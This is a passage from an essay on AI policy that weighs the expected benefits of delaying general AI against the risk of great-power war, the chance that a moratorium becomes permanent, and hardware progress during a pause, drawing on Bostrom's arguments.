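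The comparison is closer for people who also care about catastrophes short of extinction. An extra 5-point chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity adds 40 million expected deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1.5 points saves about 120 million lives in expectation, so the delay still comes out ahead in this example, but a larger war or a smaller AI risk could reverse the result.

Going ahead could also raise the risk of war. Bostrom himself warns that systems close to general AI might raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major conflict. A government that expected a rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack while it still could. An agreement to delay that both sides could verify might lower that danger, but a ban that one side tried to impose on the other could increase it. The calculation should include the difference between the risk of war with a delay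 and without one, which could be positive or negative.

### A delay that does not end

The best delay in every case above eventually ends, but a real one might not. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, either because the public comes to see superintelligence as unacceptable or because people decide each year that the next would be better. In the illustration, with a constant background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a century without general AI would be nearly as dangerous as introducing it immediately, and the total risk would keep growing after that.

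A pause that starts too early could achieve little, and people might then refuse to support another one when safety researchers could make better use of it. Bostrom also notes that hardware and methods could keep improving during a pause until people could run dangerous AI on ordinary computers, where no government could control it. A law could require a new vote to extend the delay and tie that decision to measured progress in AI safety, but this would not stop hardware from improving.
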